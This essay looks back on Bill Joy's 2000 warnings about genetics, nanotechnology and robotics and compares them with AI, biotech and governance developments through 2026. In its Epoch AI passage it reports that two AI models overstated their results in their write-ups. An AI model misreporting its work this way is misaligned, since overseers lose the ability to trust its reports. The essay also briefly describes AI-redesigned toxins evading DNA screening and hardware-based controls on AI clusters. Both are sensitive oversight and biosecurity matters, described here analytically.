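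Exam scores have risen quickly too. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. However, exam questions have known answers, and much professional work consists of deciding which question to ask.

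Models do worse at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not new to them.

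But AI can speed up research without inventing much. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, AI helping to develop better AI is the nearest thing so far to Joy's robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The main difference is that people still decide what to build, pay for it and run the factories that make the chips.

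Everyday tasks can still be difficult for AI. For example, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI only an 80% chance of playing *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of that year without special training for the game.

Robots are further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern tried it for the Wall Street Journal, a human operator controlled it remotely, and the robot took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Home robots have probably improved since, but a year ago they were well short of even Moravec's first generation.

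Moravec's 1998 paper also compares growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, and this comparison fits the record better than his four generations do. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, which had flooded long ago. Theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, while locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were peaks that the water might cover within another half century. Machines have matched people at mathematics before housework, as the comparison suggests, but they matched people at conversation, which belongs with the peaks, earlier than it suggests.

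### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on what counts as human-level machine intelligence. One of the easier tests to define is the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the machine and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank the contestants by how human they seem. In 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a machine passing before 2030 at 85%. Their median date for a separate long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to October 2033.

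A machine could pass either test and still be unable to do most jobs. Muehlhauser proposed a much stricter standard: a machine that can do 95% of occupations at least as well as a typical paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Many occupations involve physical work, so a language model alone could not meet this standard. In 2015 Muehlhauser was confident that no such machine would exist within ten years, and none did. He gave a 70% chance that one would arrive between 10 and 120 years from then. He also cited a survey of leading AI scientists that used a looser standard, "most human professions". Their median estimates were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance.

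Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029, itmania.hu reported in September in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). But the economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. He is discussing machines that far surpass people, so he could be right even if human-level machines arrive by 2030, as Joy forecast.

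Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people should worry less about the date of any single breakthrough. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He treats inventing a technology and turning it into useful products as separate stages, as they were with electricity, and he thinks that factors besides raw ability determine how well AI works in practice. He still expects jobs to change radically, and he allows that AI systems that improve themselves could break the pattern. METR's finding makes that exception harder to set aside. His argument is compatible with Joy's robot claim, because an intelligent robot could be possible by 2030 and still take many years to change most people's work.

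## The warnings about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy's case for giving up some research into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) runs as follows:

1. The products of all three technologies can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can keep spreading.
2. Small groups can misuse them with knowledge alone.
3. Companies develop them for profit, and competition drives the work forward.
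4. Defensive shields are either unachievable in time or as dangerous as the threat.
5. The only realistic course left is relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous research.

Joy quoted two personal judgements of the risk but gave no probability of disaster himself. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving.

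### Self-replication

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and had seen messages copy themselves out of control, which at worst takes down a network. He thought replicators in the physical world could do far more damage. His most extreme example was *gray goo*, a mass of runaway assemblers that would destroy living things as it multiplied. Assemblers are hypothetical molecular machines that build things atom by atom and could build copies of themselves.

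The idea of gray goo comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth. But Drexler set this example in a bottle of chemicals, and the chemicals would run out long before then. Gray goo is therefore a danger only if someone builds a replicator that can live on what it finds outdoors. Drexler thought this possible, and warned that artificial "bacteria" might reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

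Joy also cited the discovery that a chain of just 32 amino acids can speed up its own production, which suggested to him that self-replication might be more common, and harder to control, than people assumed. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy treated several enormous steps as small, including the one from such chains to a robot species. They accepted that nanotechnology was possible in theory, since Drexler and Merkle had run simulations at their own laboratory, Xerox PARC. But nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulation to a working system.

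### Knowledge and commerce

Nuclear weapons require materials that few people can get, and programmes to make biological and chemical weapons have usually been large. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would remove these obstacles and make possible what he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction. His main worry about genetics was a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Kurzweil shared this fear. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a rebuttal published that October, he wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

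Biological attacks so far suggest that knowledge alone is not enough to cause deaths, and that practical skill and access to equipment matter a great deal. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempted biological attacks killed nobody. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

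Joy argued that governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, whereas corporations were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and had no reason to publicise the dangers. Brown and Duguid replied that he had ignored society's influence on technology. In the 1950s futurists expected a small nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties drastically slowed the industry. In the year before Joy's essay, consumer boycotts had put the makers of genetically modified food on the defensive, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid added that people who predict disaster, such as Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, sometimes help to prevent it.

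Their examples show that the public can slow down an industry that needs customers and permits. The reply does little to answer Joy's fear of a deliberate plague, because a terrorist with a laboratory needs neither customers nor permits.

### Shields

Joy rejected proposed defences, comparing them to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which some prominent scientists had thought unworkable. Drexler had proposed filling the environment with nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, much as an immune system does. Joy objected that these machines might attack the biosphere they were meant to protect. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would have similar faults.

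Kurzweil responded by citing computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, he argued, but antivirus defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond much more forcefully to a replicator that could kill them. Joy was less impressed by this record, and told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that it was lucky nobody had yet sent out a virus that erased people's disk drives.

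Vaccines are a better test of Joy's claim that shields would be as dangerous as the threat, and they count against it. In 2020 scientists designed vaccines against Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genome, and regulators authorised them within the year. The vaccines used the kind of biotechnology that Joy feared, and they saved millions of lives. But the disease killed well over a million people before most countries had any vaccine, so he was right that a defence can come too late.

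### Relinquishment and its critics

Joy modelled relinquishment on the United States' decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. According to Joy, the reasoning was that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them also arms its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this policy into a treaty.

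The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention did not provide for inspections that might have exposed the programme. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

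Joy knew that verification would be difficult, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary commercial research. He proposed an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would get new protection for their intellectual property in return for allowing inspections. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and meet strong resistance.

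Kurzweil's main objection was that giving up these technologies would mean giving up cures. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on bioengineered treatments had stopped because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only specific, dangerous designs. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator contains no instructions for copying itself and must get them from a secure central server.

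Joy's and Kurzweil's positions were closer than they appear in this exchange. Joy never said which research should stop, and he thought that golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. Kurzweil wrote that they disagreed only about how finely to draw the line. He was blunter by 2003, when Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* quoted him calling relinquishment "completely ineffectual as a strategy", because the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts.

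The philosopher Max More rejected relinquishment on moral as well as practical grounds. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. Relinquishment would be an equally easy choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but More denied both conditions. He thought the chance of worldwide agreement was practically zero, and that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people while leaving the technology to others. People would also die of diseases that the technology could have cured. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he would value the free search for knowledge above mere survival. Many people who accept his practical arguments would not share that position.

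Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as pointing out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad on balance. Such disagreement is a serious problem for a policy of giving up whole fields, but less so for one aimed at a particular pathogen or machine whose only likely effect is harm.

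In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) argued against relinquishing AI. International institutions had failed to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, even though a bomb requires substantial infrastructure. He thought AI would be harder to control because there were many routes to it and researchers could work "in a garage". He also expected Joy's oath for scientists to fail, because many scientists would not share Joy's fears, governments would want military advances, and companies would pay well for discoveries. Even a scientist who meant to keep the oath could not know which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

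McGinnis wanted the US government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not choose to harm people. Panels of scientists would award grants, as they do for medical research, and the resulting systems might help guard against more dangerous ones. He argued that a machine would not automatically want power, because evolution had not shaped it. He thought indifference to human welfare was more likely and would be easier to fix, because programmers could simply make the machine take human values into account. This now looks too optimistic, because developers cannot yet guarantee what values a model will learn in training.

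### Joy's later views

Joy told Reiss in 2003, shortly after leaving Sun, that he stood by everything in the essay. He had left out detailed solutions because they would have made it less striking. Since then he had written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second proposed remedies that did not satisfy him. He still favoured an oath and wanted scientists to police themselves rather than leave the job to a central government programme. He expected them to accept this only after a catastrophe.

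Joy also guessed that Moore's law would stop holding around 2014. At a doubling every 18 months, computers would then be about 650 times as powerful as in 2000, far short of a million. He did not withdraw his forecast for 2030, but he no longer seemed to be counting on thirty years of uninterrupted growth.

According to Ito's *Brainstorm 2004 notes* (2004), Joy expected some crisis to draw attention away from terrorism, and suggested it might be a global pandemic. He thought it might bring a new respect for natural systems. By then he was more worried about disease than about robots, and in 2005 he and Kurzweil co-wrote an article in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

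In a TED talk the next year, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) described his work at the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised $200 million for vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests to defend against pandemics and biological attack. He had evidently come to think that some defences were worth building. To control dangerous products, he now proposed making companies insure themselves against catastrophe, so that a drug maker would need to convince an actuary, instead of a regulator, that its product was safe. This might work for moderate risks, but no insurer could pay for a disaster that killed most of its customers.

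Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, concluded that Joy had become a "cautiously optimistic agnostic". Joy's talk was more hopeful than his *Wired* essay, but he said that better technology would not solve the problem the essay described, and he still wanted to limit access to dangerous information. His later public conversations were often about other subjects. In Scientific American's *The Coming Entanglement* (2012), he and Hillis discussed attempts to build a second, hardier internet. Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself* describes a mostly optimistic interview about his work on batteries.

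### Nanotechnology

In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". It has still not happened. He had also expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for wider research into nanotechnology, but those profits never came. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators, because fixed machines in a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient.

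In 2024 the writer Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, noted that nanotechnology had mostly become a branch of materials science, with products such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. He suggested that Joy's essay might be partly to blame, since the US government's nanotechnology programme began in 2000 and never pursued Drexler's assemblers. If so, the loss could be large. Pethokoukis quotes Eli Dourado's estimate that even a 1% chance of doubling the world's output would make it worth about a trillion dollars to bring the technology forward by a year. A simpler explanation for the lack of assemblers is that nobody knew how to build one.

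### Genetics

Nobody is known to have carried out a mass attack with an engineered pathogen. In 2008, Lucas Graves wrote in *Wired*, in *Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer*, that none of the GNR technologies had advanced far enough for Joy's scenario. In 2024, Pethokoukis found gene editing "more promising than scary", and he had good evidence, since regulators in Britain and the United States had approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. The broad relinquishment that Kurzweil opposed would have denied patients this treatment.

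The dangers have become more concrete since then. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. These are among the simplest viruses, with about 5,400 genetic letters compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes Covid-19. The model's developers had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, which is close to the limit on dangerous information that Joy asked for in 2006.

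Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer and found that many of the new versions escaped detection. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This screening is possible because an attacker needs physical DNA as well as knowledge, though someone with the right equipment could make the DNA without ordering it.

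Scientists have come closest to what Joy proposed in their response to mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought that building one would take at least another decade, and asked researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for it.

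Experts proposed giving up mirror bacteria, a self-replicating technology, before they existed, because of what they might do. Dertouzos had doubted that anyone could judge such effects in advance. The experts would still allow work on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which may make good drugs, so their proposal is an example of what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. It also has an advantage over a ban on AI, because mirror bacteria have little commercial value.

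### Robotics and AI

No robot can yet make evolved copies of itself without people. Developers train the most advanced AI on thousands of scarce chips in enormous data centres, so it does not fit Joy's claim that GNR needs no large facilities or rare materials. McGinnis's researcher in a garage could not compete with those developers.

This makes AI easier to monitor than either man expected. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limiting advanced AI, would require chip makers to build controls into their hardware. Any connected cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. About 250 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, working with 16-bit numbers, would reach that threshold. But a finished model can run on much smaller machines, which weakens such a scheme. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, or a thief steals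 them, many people can use it, and Joy's fear about freely copied knowledge applies again.

Pethokoukis wrote in 2024 that AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future needs us, "at least as workers". People in the industry have since raised much wider fears. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers took the kind of personal responsibility Joy wanted from scientists, but they did not promise to stop work.

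Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would delay the most powerful AI, whereas Joy wanted people to consider never building it.

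Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think that training should stop altogether, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Others oppose even a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Testing requirements could have that effect, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The waiting period would instead hold back whichever companies had the strongest models, including Anthropic.

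Another argument against delay is that it may prolong the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that Pethokoukis discusses in *AI acceleration*, models this possibility. If a certain level of technology is dangerous for as long as people remain at it, faster growth can get them past it sooner and make them rich enough to spend more on safety. The argument is weaker where the danger comes from the speed of change itself. In that case, Amodei's waiting period would give people time to examine each model before it helps build a stronger one.
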